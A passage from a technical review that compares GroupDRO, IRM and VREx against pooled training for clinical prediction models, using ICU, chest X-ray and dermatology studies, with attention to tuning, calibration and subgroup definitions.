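Poor settings are the most likely explanation for the failure of VREx and GroupDRO. Both methods come close to ordinary training when a setting is zero. With a penalty weight of zero, VREx minimises the plain average of the group risks, and with a step size of zero, GroupDRO keeps its equal weights. Unless one of the groups was tiny, a developer who tried small values should have found a model not far behind dropout. Either nobody ran such a search, or the collapse did not show up among the held-out patients used to choose the settings. The supplement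 lists ten settings that Cheng and colleagues tuned for cDEEP, including the learning rate, the number of layers and the strength of its own penalty, but it does not list GroupDRO's step size, the penalty weights of IRM and VREx, or a warm-up.

Using one network to predict all six outcomes could have made matters worse, because a group's loss is presumably a sum over the six tasks. GroupDRO could then give most of the weight to a group that is hard to predict for just one outcome, and the network would learn the other five mainly from that group's patients.

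The choice of loss is another complication. cDEEP trains on *focal loss*, which gives less weight to cases that the model already predicts well. For predicted risk $\hat y$ and outcome $y$, it is

$$-\alpha\, y\,(1-\hat y)^\gamma \ln \hat y \;-\; (1-\alpha)(1-y)\,\hat y^{\,\gamma} \ln(1-\hat y).$$

Log loss is lowest when the predicted risk equals the true risk, but focal loss usually isn't. With $\gamma = 2$ and equal weight on both outcomes, the prediction that minimises focal loss for patients with a true risk of 20% is about 37%. If the rival methods used this loss too, the IRMv1 penalty no longer worked as a test of calibration, and VREx and GroupDRO compared the groups using a loss that accurate probabilities don't usually minimise.

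GroupDRO doesn't always fail on intensive care records. With hospitals as the groups, Rockenschaub and colleagues found that it was the only one of five special training methods that never did worse than ordinary training. The collapse is best read as showing how much damage these methods can do when set up carelessly. The gains on older patients may also partly reflect the set-up, since a better-tuned dropout model might have narrowed them.

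### Very narrow intervals

The published 95% intervals are too narrow, because the data contain far fewer independent cases than the intervals imply. For kidney injury in older patients, IRM's interval runs from 0.873 to 0.874 and VREx scores 0.865, but the difference is less conclusive than such a narrow interval suggests.

Each patient contributes 74 predictions on average. Two successive predictions share nearly all their history and 22 of the 24 hours in which the outcome can occur, so they are almost the same observation. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, should therefore resample whole patients. Cheng and colleagues don't state whether they resampled patients or single predictions, and in one place they attribute their uncertainty intervals to 100 cross-validation folds rather than to a bootstrap.

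The published margin of error on the AUROC for death is 0.002, which suggests that it was calculated over single predictions rather than admissions. In the older test patients, 5,803 admissions ended in death, and each can supply up to twelve positive predictions, or nearly 70,000 in all. A standard approximation for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives a margin of about 0.002 if all these predictions are independent and about 0.006 if each death counts once.

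IRM's lead of 0.023 over dropout for death holds even with the wider margin. GroupDRO's lead of 0.006 over VREx is less certain, although testing both on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference than their separate margins suggest. A bootstrap also doesn't capture variation between training runs, because it resamples the test data for one trained model. Networks that differ only in their random starting point could easily score a few thousandths apart, and all the gains for delirium and sepsis are about that size.

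### Outcomes that depend on the kind of case

Even with clinical groups, some of the outcomes in this study would be awkward to compare. The supplement counts any lactate above 2 mmol/L as circulatory failure, regardless of blood pressure. The late rise in lactate after heart surgery would therefore qualify, so a model could predict this label well for surgical patients without warning of anything clinically important.

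Sepsis has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues identify it from the SOFA score, which measures organ failure from any cause, and don't mention requiring an infection. If they used the score alone, an injured patient with failing organs would count as septic.

Most of these labels also exist only where staff ran the relevant test. Cheng and colleagues exclude predictions without a label, which make up 78% of those about circulatory failure and 94% of those about ARDS. About three quarters of the remaining ARDS labels are positive, so random scores would reach an AUPRC of roughly 0.75. Dropout's 0.805 in older patients and IRM's 0.823 are therefore less impressive than they look. The exclusions may also leave a different kind of sample in each category.

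### cDEEP's own route to stable inputs

Cheng and colleagues had good reason to want cDEEP to perform best and focused their tuning on it, but its results still bear on the idea behind IRM because it looks for stable relations by selecting inputs. During training, it learns a probability that each input, at each time lag, directly affects an outcome. It adds a penalty for every input it keeps, then drops those whose probability is below a threshold. On average, 18.5 of the 39 inputs remain.

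A theorem in the paper states that a model using only the true causes of an outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error when anything except the outcome's own mechanism can change. But the method treats an input as a cause if changing it changes the prediction, and consequences of the outcome pass that test as easily as causes. For kidney injury, one of the inputs it selects as a cause is creatinine, the blood value that doctors use to diagnose the condition. In the supplement, Cheng and colleagues concede that the links may not be causal in the clinical sense.

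They also trained the version shown in the two tables above, which starts from the selected inputs and then learns from all 39. It beat the restricted version for all six outcomes on later patients and for five on older patients. The largest difference was for sepsis in later patients, where AUPRC was 0.836 with all inputs and 0.716 with the selected ones. The theorem may still hold for a shift extreme enough to make the discarded inputs misleading, but neither the shift to older patients nor the shift to later ones was that extreme.

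### From general units to cardiac units

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) divide patients by kind of case, or at least by the unit that admitted them, in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units of the Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients from its two cardiac units. The model used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Its 59,351 input features did not include the reason for the visit.

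The practical question is whether one risk score can work for all patients. More than half of American hospitals with intensive care have a single unit for all critically ill patients, and an established score, APACHE II, is known to perform worse for patients with heart disease.

Schrouff and colleagues compared the model's accuracy across age groups and between the sexes. The gap between the best and worst age groups was about 7 percentage points in both settings, but the groups ranked differently. The model was comparatively inaccurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and comparatively accurate for them in the cardiac ones. The gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7.

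They then tried to repair the age gap by adjusting the finished model's predictions. They aimed for *equalised odds*, where the model detects the same share of long stays and raises false alarms at the same rate in every age group. On the general units, the repair worked almost perfectly, and the accuracy gap shrank from 7 points to 0.8. On the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and raised the violation of equalised odds from 0.05 to 0.16.

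Unlike GroupDRO, this repair acts on predictions after training. But GroupDRO's guarantee wouldn't cover the cardiac patients either, because they aren't a mixture of medical, surgical and trauma patients.

To find out how the units differed, Schrouff and colleagues tested each part of the data in turn. They drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then trained a classifier to tell general from cardiac patients using only the variables earlier in the diagram. They used it to reweight the patients so that the two groups matched on those variables. If the next variable's average still differed between the groups, the type of unit had a direct effect on it.

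The general and cardiac patients differed in age, sex (50% of the general patients were men, against 65% of the cardiac patients), treatments, and five of the 30 existing illnesses examined. Their laboratory values, vital signs and outcome did not differ significantly once the earlier variables matched.

If the last result held exactly, a long stay would be equally likely in both kinds of unit for patients with the same age, sex, illnesses and treatments. The units would then differ only in their mix of patients and care, and in that case IRM and pooled training end up with the same predictor.

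But the test is too weak to establish this. It compares averages, so if a drug predicts a long stay in one unit and a short one in another, the two associations could cancel out. Some of the groups it compares are also small. Among older men with a solid tumour who were receiving drugs to support their circulation, 55 were in the general units and 16 in the cardiac ones. Schrouff and colleagues recommend the method for finding problems and warn against using it to declare a feature invariant.

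They also considered a stricter remedy that keeps only the features that provably preserve fairness between the two settings. Under their diagram, no observed variable qualifies, so the model would have no inputs.

Schrouff and colleagues also keep the three source units pooled throughout. They report accuracy by age and sex, but not separately for medical, surgical and trauma patients, even though the data include the type of unit.

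### Separate cohorts for circulatory disease, injury and surgery

The closest match to the three categories is in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (Xu, Konz and colleagues, 2026), which sorted intensive care stays by the main diagnosis at discharge. MIMIC-IV supplied 20,128 stays for circulatory disease and 7,746 for injury. An older part of the Boston data added 10,020 circulatory and 4,480 injury stays, and a hospital in Seoul added 5,391 surgical cases.

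Xu and colleagues split each cohort separately by age, type of disease, period or drug dose, then trained on one slice and tested on the others. They did not test across cohorts, for example by training on circulatory disease and injury and testing on surgery. In the MIMIC-IV circulatory cohort, the disease slices are heart disease from narrowed arteries, valve disease, diseases of the heart muscle and other heart conditions, and strokes and related disorders. These patients differ a good deal, but their conditions all belong to one chapter of the diagnosis codes.

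The task is also different. The paper's model, PhysioWorld, predicts a patient's next vital signs under a given course of treatment. Of the three methods, the paper compares it only with IRM. The table gives the root mean squared error on MIMIC-IV, averaged over nine vital signs, so lower is better.

| Prediction error when the test patients differ in | Nothing | Age | Disease | Period | Vasopressor dose | Sedative dose |
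|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading carried forward | 10.57 | 10.86 | 11.07 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| Ordinary network | 7.95 | 9.34 | 10.68 | 9.46 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
| IRM | 9.31 | 10.75 | 11.12 | 10.65 | 12.35 | 12.10 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 8.26 | 8.15 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

IRM did worse than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters in every column, including the one where nothing changed. For patients with another type of circulatory disease, it was no better than assuming the next reading would equal the last.

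This result calls for caution for several reasons. The rival methods ran with published default settings, but IRM's penalty weight has no dependable default. Each model trained on one slice at a time, whereas IRM needs at least two groups to compare. The paper's description of the rivals mentions only features that are invariant "across training slices", so it is unclear which groups IRM used. Xu and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, were also testing their own method.

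A further experiment is more informative because it tests whether IRM found the kind of relation it is designed to find. Xu and colleagues set the recorded drug doses to zero and measured how each model's predictions changed. Pharmacology determines the right direction of change. Without a vasopressor, for example, the predicted blood pressure should drop. IRM's predictions changed more than those of any other method, by 1.60 units on average against 1.08 for the ordinary network. But they changed in the right direction only 47% of the time, which is close to chance and to the ordinary network's 46%.

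Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is falling, so higher doses are associated with lower pressure in the records. A model that learns this association gets the drug's effect backwards. IRM can't be expected to correct the error, because doctors treat falling pressure this way at every age, in every disease and in every year. The association is stable across groups even though it isn't causal, and comparing groups can only reveal habits that differ between them. The same would be true of trauma, surgery and internal disease wherever the three teams treat patients the same way. Where their practice differs, as when trauma teams deliberately tolerate low blood pressure, IRM would at least have a difference between groups that it could use.

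PhysioWorld avoids the problem by taking the directions of 70 drug effects from textbook knowledge. When Xu and colleagues estimated those directions from the training records instead, the estimates agreed with pharmacology for only 48% of the effects, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

They also compared forecasting methods across all five cohorts when the sedative dose changed. Each purely data-driven method had at least one cohort where it performed close to simply repeating the last reading, and that cohort varied from method to method. A ranking of methods from patients with circulatory disease may therefore not hold for injured or surgical patients.

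The date split in Cheng and colleagues' study may also have put some patients in the wrong set. Xu and colleagues divided patients by period using a MIMIC-IV field that places a patient's first admission in a window of several years, such as 2014 to 2016. A cut at 2014 falls inside that window. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they assigned those patients, and they give the boundary as "before 2014" in the paper but "before or in 2014" in the supplement. If some patients were misassigned, the two sets would be more alike than their labels suggest, which would make it even harder to attribute the collapse of GroupDRO and VREx to the passage of time.

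### The missing measurements

None of these studies reports the error separately for trauma, surgical and medical patients under any of the three methods. The audit of the Swiss alarm system by Hoche and colleagues reports errors by clinical group, but for a single ordinary model and mostly for organ systems. We therefore don't know from these studies how much GroupDRO lowers the log loss of the worst clinical category, or how much worse it does on the others. Studies of demographic groups do report such numbers, but age and sex relate to the meaning of a test result differently than the reason for admission does.

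It is also unknown how the three methods compare on a category missing from training. Schrouff and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by moving from general to cardiac units, but none of these studies repeated the test with IRM, VREx or GroupDRO in place of the pooled model. The studies also do not report calibration by category, although both the IRMv1 penalty and the alarm audit suggest that differences would appear there.

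Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Schrouff and colleagues included the reason for admission in their models, so it is also unclear whether the methods would improve a model that includes it.

The data for these measurements exist. MIMIC records the type of unit and the discharge diagnosis, and the injury cohort of 7,746 stays is larger than many clinical datasets.

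## Does the worst-off known group gain over ordinary training?

The worst-off group usually does not gain when groups are defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Pfohl and colleagues tried GroupDRO and several simpler alternatives on five clinical prediction tasks, and few of them beat pooled training for any group. They did not test IRM or VREx. GroupDRO has done better in medical imaging, but simply balancing the groups often works just as well there.

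### Five tasks in three databases

Three of the tasks used data from 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. The models used records made before the admission to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two tasks were to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III (an earlier version of the Boston database) and 30,680 in eICU.

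Pfohl and colleagues grouped the patients by six age bands, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, always one at a time. They compared pooled training with four alternatives:

- separate training, which fits a model for each group on that group's patients alone
- balanced training, which draws the same number of patients from each group for every batch
- worst-group selection, which chooses the stopping time and other settings by the loss or AUROC of the worst group
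- GroupDRO in five versions: the plain one, two that adjust for group size in opposite directions, and the ones based on entropy and on AUROC.

Separate and balanced training are important baselines because they are so simple. In the invented hospital, a separate trauma model avoids trade-offs with the other groups but trains on only 15% of the patients. Balanced training uses all the patients and gives each group a weight of one third. GroupDRO starts with the same weights and adjusts them during training.

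For each combination of settings, the researchers trained five networks, each with a different fifth of the training data held out. They tested the networks on a quarter of the patients, then resampled those patients 1,000 times and computed the difference from pooled training each time. The 95% intervals combine all five networks, so they include some of the variation between training runs.

Pfohl and colleagues tuned the models in a way that favoured pooled training. They chose the learning rate, network size and dropout that worked best for pooled training, then reused them for GroupDRO. For GroupDRO, they tuned the step size, the size adjustment, the sampling and the stopping rule. Sagawa and colleagues had found that GroupDRO can need much stronger regularisation than pooled training, so tuning all the settings for GroupDRO might have improved its results.

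### Small gains for some, losses for the young

The table lists the main exceptions for death in hospital at Stanford, where an alternative did measurably better than pooled training for some group.

| Method | Group that gained | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Ages 75 to 90 | Calibration error | −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.00045 |
| Balanced training | Black patients | Calibration error | −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.00048 |
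| Separate training | Ages 18 to 30 | Calibration error | −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.00058 |
| Separate training | Ages 30 to 45 | Calibration error | −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| Worst-group selection | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUROC | +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |
| Worst-group selection | Women | AUROC | +0.0070 | 0.00019 to 0.015 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between a patient's predicted risk and the observed death rate among patients with similar predictions. For ages 75 to 90, a group in which 4.1% of patients die, GroupDRO roughly halved this error, from 0.0068 under pooled training (about 0.7 percentage points) to about 0.3 percentage points. That would be worth having, but loss and AUROC did not measurably improve.

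Chance could explain several of these exceptions. Each method has 39 comparisons (13 groups on three measures), and even a method identical to pooled training would appear to help in about one of them. Only the gain from separate training at ages 30 to 45 has an interval far from zero.

When the groups were age bands or racial and ethnic groups, choosing settings by the worst group's AUROC did not improve that group's AUROC. It raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 but made overall calibration worse.

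When the groups were age bands, GroupDRO did some harm, raising loss and calibration error and lowering AUROC, mainly for younger patients. The AUROC-based version did the most harm and the entropy-based version the least. Base rates probably explain part of this. The death rate rises from 0.6% at ages 30 to 45 to 4.1% at ages 75 to 90, so plain GroupDRO shifts weight to the oldest patients. In many training batches, the AUROC-based version can't compute an AUROC for the youngest patients because none of them died.

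The results on the other tasks were little better for GroupDRO. In predicting long stays, separate training and some versions of GroupDRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. No method improved the prediction of readmission. In both intensive care databases, pooled training did best overall, for the worst group, and for each group separately. When an alternative helped, it was more often a simple one, which also needs less tuning than GroupDRO.

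The study could have missed a modest gain in the smaller groups. About 170 of the Stanford patients aged 18 to 30 died, and only some 40 of those deaths are in the test set. The interval for the pooled model's AUROC in that group runs from 0.64 to 0.80. The study gives good evidence that none of these methods helps reliably, but weaker evidence that they never help a small group.

### From age bands to clinical categories

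Pooled training could fit each group's own pattern in this study because the networks were flexible, most groups had thousands of patients, and the inputs included age and sex (and, at Stanford, race and ethnicity). This left little for reweighting to correct. The same should be true of trauma, surgery and internal disease when the reason for admission is an input and each category has thousands of patients.

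If the model does not receive the reason for admission, the result carries over less well. The meaning of a high lactate probably differs more between injury and infection than between men and women, so omitting the category should harm a pooled model more than omitting sex would. GroupDRO doesn't supply the missing information and can only reduce one group's errors by increasing another's. Training a separate model for each group does use the category, and may help more for clinical groups than it did for demographic ones.

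The age bands are the grouping most like clinical categories in having very unequal death rates. GroupDRO did harm with the age bands, so a developer who applies plain GroupDRO to trauma, surgery and internal disease should expect a similar problem.

Pfohl and colleagues note that the alternatives might do better with simpler models, fewer patients or a tiny minority group. Even their smallest group at Stanford had 8,189 patients, so small datasets remain an open question. They also looked at one characteristic at a time, which can hide a problem in a combination such as young women of one ethnicity. They conclude that these methods are unlikely to improve on pooled training, but caution that their results don't show pooled training is good enough for fair care.

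### Chest X-rays and the 50% threshold

GroupDRO looks much better in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods, including IRM but not VREx, on 12 datasets. Two of the datasets contain chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, and the task is to tell whether an image shows any abnormality. Each group combines race, gender and the correct answer, for example Black women with a normal X-ray.

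| | Pooled training | IRM | GroupDRO | Balanced sampling | Fixed balancing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: worst-group accuracy | 68.9% | 67.7% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 71.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR: average accuracy | 78.2% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR: AUROC | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| CheXpert: worst-group accuracy | 50.2% | 34.4% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| CheXpert: average accuracy | 86.9% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
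| CheXpert: AUROC | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| CheXpert: calibration error | 8.6% | 4.4% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 20.9% |

These are best-case figures, because Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test images.

A hospital could get much of the 24-point gain on CheXpert by keeping the pooled model and lowering its 50% threshold for the rarer of the two answers. That answer applies to only about 10% of the images, so the pooled model seldom gives it a probability above 50%. All images in a group have the same correct answer, so a group with the rare answer gets a low accuracy even if the model ranks its images well. Training that gives the rare answer more weight raises those probabilities, so more images cross the threshold. AUROC hardly changes, while calibration gets much worse.

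A further test by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They ran GroupDRO without race and gender, so that the only groups were the two answers, and worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was still 74.7%. The gain came from balancing the answers, and the demographic labels added nothing. IRM's low worst-group accuracy of 34.4% probably reflects the threshold too, since its AUROC and calibration were both better than with pooled training.

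On MIMIC-CXR, where the answers split about 60 to 40, the demographic labels did matter. GroupDRO reached 74.4% with them, more than two points above both kinds of balancing. Without them it reached 67.4%, slightly below pooled training. This is the better evidence for GroupDRO, although part of the gain again came from redistributing errors, since average accuracy and AUROC both fell.

Jeong and colleagues' chest X-ray figures for pooled training, GroupDRO and fixed weights are identical to the CheXpert figures in this table. They are presumably the same results, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

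The benchmark has two more medical datasets, but their results are hard to use because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For clinical notes, pooled training has a worst-group accuracy of 18.7% in one table and 83.1% in another.

Across 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found that existing methods help with some problems and not others. In one experiment, they trained a network's features in the ordinary way and balanced only the training of its final layer. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 8.1 points where a shortcut misled the model and 11.9 points where one answer was much rarer than the other, but did not change where some kinds of case were less common. Rare deaths are an example of the second problem, and trauma patients in a mostly medical hospital are an example of the third.

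### Bandages and skin types

In the ISIC collection of skin lesion photographs, bandages appear on benign lesions but not on malignant ones, so a model can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign. GroupDRO is meant for this sort of shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) pasted bandages onto some of the images of malignant lesions to create a small group for which the shortcut fails.

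They also used the Fitzpatrick dataset, where the imbalance is real. It labels skin from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest), and malignant lesions are more common in images of light skin. Here the groups combine skin type with three kinds of lesion: benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a growth).

| | Bandages: average accuracy | Bandages: worst-group accuracy | Skin types: average AUROC | Skin types: worst-group AUROC | Malignant lesions, skin types 5 and 6: AUROC |
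|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.803 | 0.556 | 0.810 | 0.617 | 0.810 |
| Fixed balancing weights | 0.793 | 0.593 | 0.803 | 0.673 | 0.853 |
| Balanced retraining of the final layer | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.813 |
| GroupDRO | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.848 |
| GroupDRO, adjusted for group size | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.647 | 0.877 |

On the bandage images, GroupDRO raised accuracy by 20 points in the worst group and by four points on average, even though it increased the weight of the wrong groups. GroupDRO averages the loss within each group, so the few malignant lesions with a bandage had far more influence from the start than their number would give them. The network soon fitted them, their training loss dropped, and the weight moved to the two groups without bandages.

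This only partly explains the gain. If equal weighting of the small group were enough, fixed balancing weights should have worked about as well, but they reached only 0.593. The gap may be due to differences in how the two methods sampled their batches. Adjusting for group size made GroupDRO put most of the weight on malignant lesions with a bandage, as intended, and accuracy rose a little further.

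The skin-type results are less favourable. For malignant lesions on the darkest skin, GroupDRO raised AUROC from 0.810 to 0.848, and to 0.877 with the size adjustment. Fixed weights raised it to 0.853 and lowered the average less. They also had the highest worst-group AUROC of the methods in the table, though the differences in worst-group AUROC are no larger than the variation between runs.

Some of the improvement in equality came from worse performance on a group that had been doing better. For non-neoplastic lesions, the gap between the best and worst skin types shrank from 0.083 to 0.030 under the adjusted version. AUROC on dark skin (types 5 and 6) fell from 0.855 to 0.788, while on light skin (types 1 and 2) it barely changed, from 0.777 to 0.782.

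### What GroupDRO needs in order to help

GroupDRO's clearest successes are on Waterbirds and on the bandage images. In both cases, a strong shortcut works for most of the training data but fails for a small minority, and the developer knows which examples belong to that minority. The groups are also defined by both the shortcut and the correct answer, so the conflict between the two is visible in the group losses.

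Groups defined by trauma, surgery and internal disease usually lack this last feature. Suppose a model for predicting death relies on whether staff ordered a certain test, which they do routinely after surgery but only for very sick medical patients. It would misjudge surgical patients who had the test and recovered, and medical patients who died without it. A developer who suspected this could define groups by the test and the outcome. The three broad categories mix the misjudged patients with everyone else, so GroupDRO might never give them extra weight.

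High loss is an unreliable way to find such patients. Kumar and colleagues tried JTT, which trains a pooled model, then trains again with more weight on the training examples the first model got wrong. Only 1% to 3% of those images showed malignant lesions with a bandage, and worst-group accuracy did not improve. The rest had a high loss for other reasons, such as being hard to classify.

An incomplete list of groups can also make results worse. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that, when the developer knows only some of the groups, training for the worst known group either brings no improvement for some overlooked group or allows a solution with a higher risk for that group than pooled training gives. A hospital that trains for the worst of its three categories could therefore lose accuracy on, for example, burns patients it records under trauma.

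Under the right conditions, simple balancing captures much of the gain, but the share varies widely. Balancing matched GroupDRO on CheXpert, did at least as well on skin types, and fell behind on MIMIC-CXR and the bandage images. The ranking also depends on tuning. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% for fixed weights and 78.6% for GroupDRO, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reached 84.6% with GroupDRO and a strong L2 penalty, and 90.5% after adjusting for group size. GroupDRO may have scored lower in Yang and colleagues' study because their search did not vary the strength of the L2 penalty. Since balancing has no step size to tune, it makes sense to try it first and use GroupDRO only if it improves on balancing.

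### Work from 2026

Several papers from 2026 change how GroupDRO weights patients or apply it to new problems. The most favourable figure comes from Konti and colleagues, whose excess-loss method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with competing methods across tabular and imaging data. The method's advantage is much smaller, or absent, on the cardiovascular survey and the records from four hospitals.

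*Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also reports a gain on health records, using multiple sclerosis data from several sources. It extends the worst-group idea from prediction to treatment. The method looks for one treatment policy that does well even in the source where it does worst, and on held-out data that source appeared to do better than under the alternatives. The researchers estimated this gain from records of patients whose doctors had followed other policies, which is less certain than checking a prediction against a known outcome. The groups are data sources, so the result provides little evidence about different kinds of patient within one hospital.

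With a large step size and little data, GroupDRO can put nearly all its weight on a single hard group, a failure that small hospitals could easily run into. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality. The stronger the penalty, the closer the method comes to balanced training. One of the paper's groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has five training scans. Reweighting can make a network fit those scans perfectly, but five are too few to represent how varied the disease is.

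Patients within a group can differ a great deal as well. A trauma group may consist mostly of fractures with a few severe head injuries, and a good average for the group can hide poor predictions for the latter. *DuetMoE* (2026), a method for medical images, therefore replaces each group's average loss with a worst case over the patients in it:

$$R_g^{\text{rob}} = \max_q \sum_{j \in g} q_j L_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in g} q_j \ln(n_g q_j) \le \rho_g.$$

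Here $L_j$ is the loss of patient $j$, $n_g$ is the number of patients in the group, and the weights $q_j$ are non-negative and add up to one. The limit $\rho_g$ sets how far the weights can be from equal. At $\rho_g = 0$ every patient in the group has the same weight, and the method reduces to group-balanced training. A higher limit protects unlabelled subgroups better, but it also gives more weight to patients with wrong labels or unpredictable outcomes.

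### More patients or better measurements

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that a hospital may have to change the data it collects to improve predictions for a group its model predicts poorly. They suggest collecting data from more patients in that group, or recording additional information that makes the outcome less noisy. Which would help depends on why the group's loss is high.

In the invented hospital, the pooled model's loss for surgical patients is 0.15, and the best achievable is 0.11. Training on more surgical patients could close some of that gap, because the model would estimate their pattern more accurately. For trauma patients the gap is only 0.01, so neither more patients nor reweighting would help much, and a larger improvement would require new information about each patient.

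Konti and colleagues prove a result that supports the second route. Suppose two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests on record. The best achievable loss for the group with extra tests is no higher than for the other, provided that the model can ignore those tests and predict without them. This holds for the best possible model, but a real model trained on few patients may fit noise in the extra tests and predict worse.

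In the Swiss alarm system that Hoche and colleagues audited, neurological patients were the most likely to have no lactate test on record. More frequent tests might improve predictions for them, but would not correct a doubtful outcome label.

A developer can check whether more patients from the worst-off group would help by training on half of that group and then on all of it, with the other groups unchanged. If the group's loss on new patients is about the same both times, adding more patients like them will probably help little. If the loss is lower with the whole group, the hospital could collect more cases or train jointly with other hospitals. Pfohl and colleagues mention methods for training jointly without moving the records to one place.

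They also suggest *pretraining*, which means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task. The evidence from X-rays is mixed. When Yang and colleagues pretrained CheXpert models on larger collections of ordinary photographs, worst-group accuracy under pooled training rose from 40.4% to 48.7% for one type of network but fell from 59.2% to 51.4% for another. Pretraining on medical records or scans may transfer better because they are closer to the task.

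## Do the methods help at hospitals or in years not seen in training?

A hospital that adopts a prediction model usually needs it to work on patients who were not in the training data. Researchers have tested GroupDRO, IRM and VREx on this problem, although GroupDRO's guarantee does not cover new groups. Most tests up to 2023 found little or no gain over pooled training. Three papers from 2026 report more favourable results, but their gains are either small or hard to attribute to one part of the method. The groups in nearly all of these tests are regions, hospitals or periods, not kinds of clinical case.

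### American regions that turned out to be alike

Zhang and colleagues used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital for 30,680 eICU patients. They trained on about 18,000 patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on 10,827 from the South, which they chose because its demographics looked the most distinct. In a second experiment, on chest X-rays, they trained on the Boston and Stanford collections and tested on PadChest, which comes from a hospital outside the United States.

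| AUROC in the test group | Death, South | Eight X-ray findings, PadChest | Pneumonia only, PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| Pooled training on the test group's own patients | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.841 |

The last row shows whether southern patients differed enough to test the methods. If they did, a model trained on other southern patients should have had an advantage, but it did worse than the model trained on the other three regions, which had more patients to learn from. Adding southern patients to the pooled data made no difference (0.878). Since there was no shortfall in performance for the special methods to correct, this experiment can show that they do harm but not that they help. The drops in performance for IRM and VREx are also smaller than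 the standard deviation between repeated runs (0.01 to 0.02).

Although the South's demographics differed, the records apparently had the same relation to death there as elsewhere. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this is because eICU covers 208 hospitals, so nearly every test hospital probably resembles at least one training hospital.

PadChest differed meaningfully from the two American collections used for training. For pneumonia, the model trained on those collections scored 0.12 below one trained on PadChest images, and the three methods scored within 0.007 of pooled training. The standard deviations for pneumonia were between 0.03 and 0.08, so this test could have missed a modest gain. The methods also had only two training groups to compare.

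### Planting a false cue

Because the regions were so alike, Zhang and colleagues added an artificial difference by giving the model an extra yes-or-no input that matched the outcome except in a set share of patients. In the South it was wrong for 90% of patients, so a model that relied on it would rank low-risk patients above high-risk ones.

| AUROC in the South | Pooled training | GroupDRO | IRM | VREx |
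|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% in the training regions | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.347 | 0.349 |
| Cue wrong for 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.704 | 0.702 |
| Cue wrong for 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.871 |

With the strongest cue, all four methods did worse than random scoring, which gives 0.5. IRM and VREx gained about 0.04 over pooled training, whereas leaving out the cue would have gained 0.57. With the weakest cue, there was little to correct because the cue was no better than chance on average across the training regions.

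IRM failed even though three training groups are more than enough for one planted spurious feature by the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. That threshold describes the ideal solution of a linear problem, whereas the researchers trained a neural network and chose its settings by AUROC on held-out patients from the training regions. The spurious feature is an excellent predictor in those regions, and a perfect one in one of them. Choosing settings this way favours whichever model relies on the feature most, because a penalty strong enough to remove that reliance would have lowered the AUROC.

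A second set of runs supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on 1,846 patients from hospitals with no recorded region, where they had made the cue wrong half the time. With the strongest cue, pooled training's score rose from 0.305 to 0.678, while GroupDRO reached 0.677, IRM 0.733 and VREx 0.612. The gain of 0.37 from changing the validation patients was far larger than the gain from any change of method. IRM scored 0.055 higher than pooled training in this setting, but pooled training's results varied a lot between repeats.

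### More varied training groups

Another experiment altered a real input, the patient's weight at admission. The researchers added noise with a mean of $+\lambda$ for patients who died and $-\lambda$ for survivors, using a different $\lambda$ in each region. In the South $\lambda$ was −1, which reversed the artificial link between weight and death. The paper's description of the set-up and its results give different figures for how much $\lambda$ varied between the training regions. The table uses the figures from the results.

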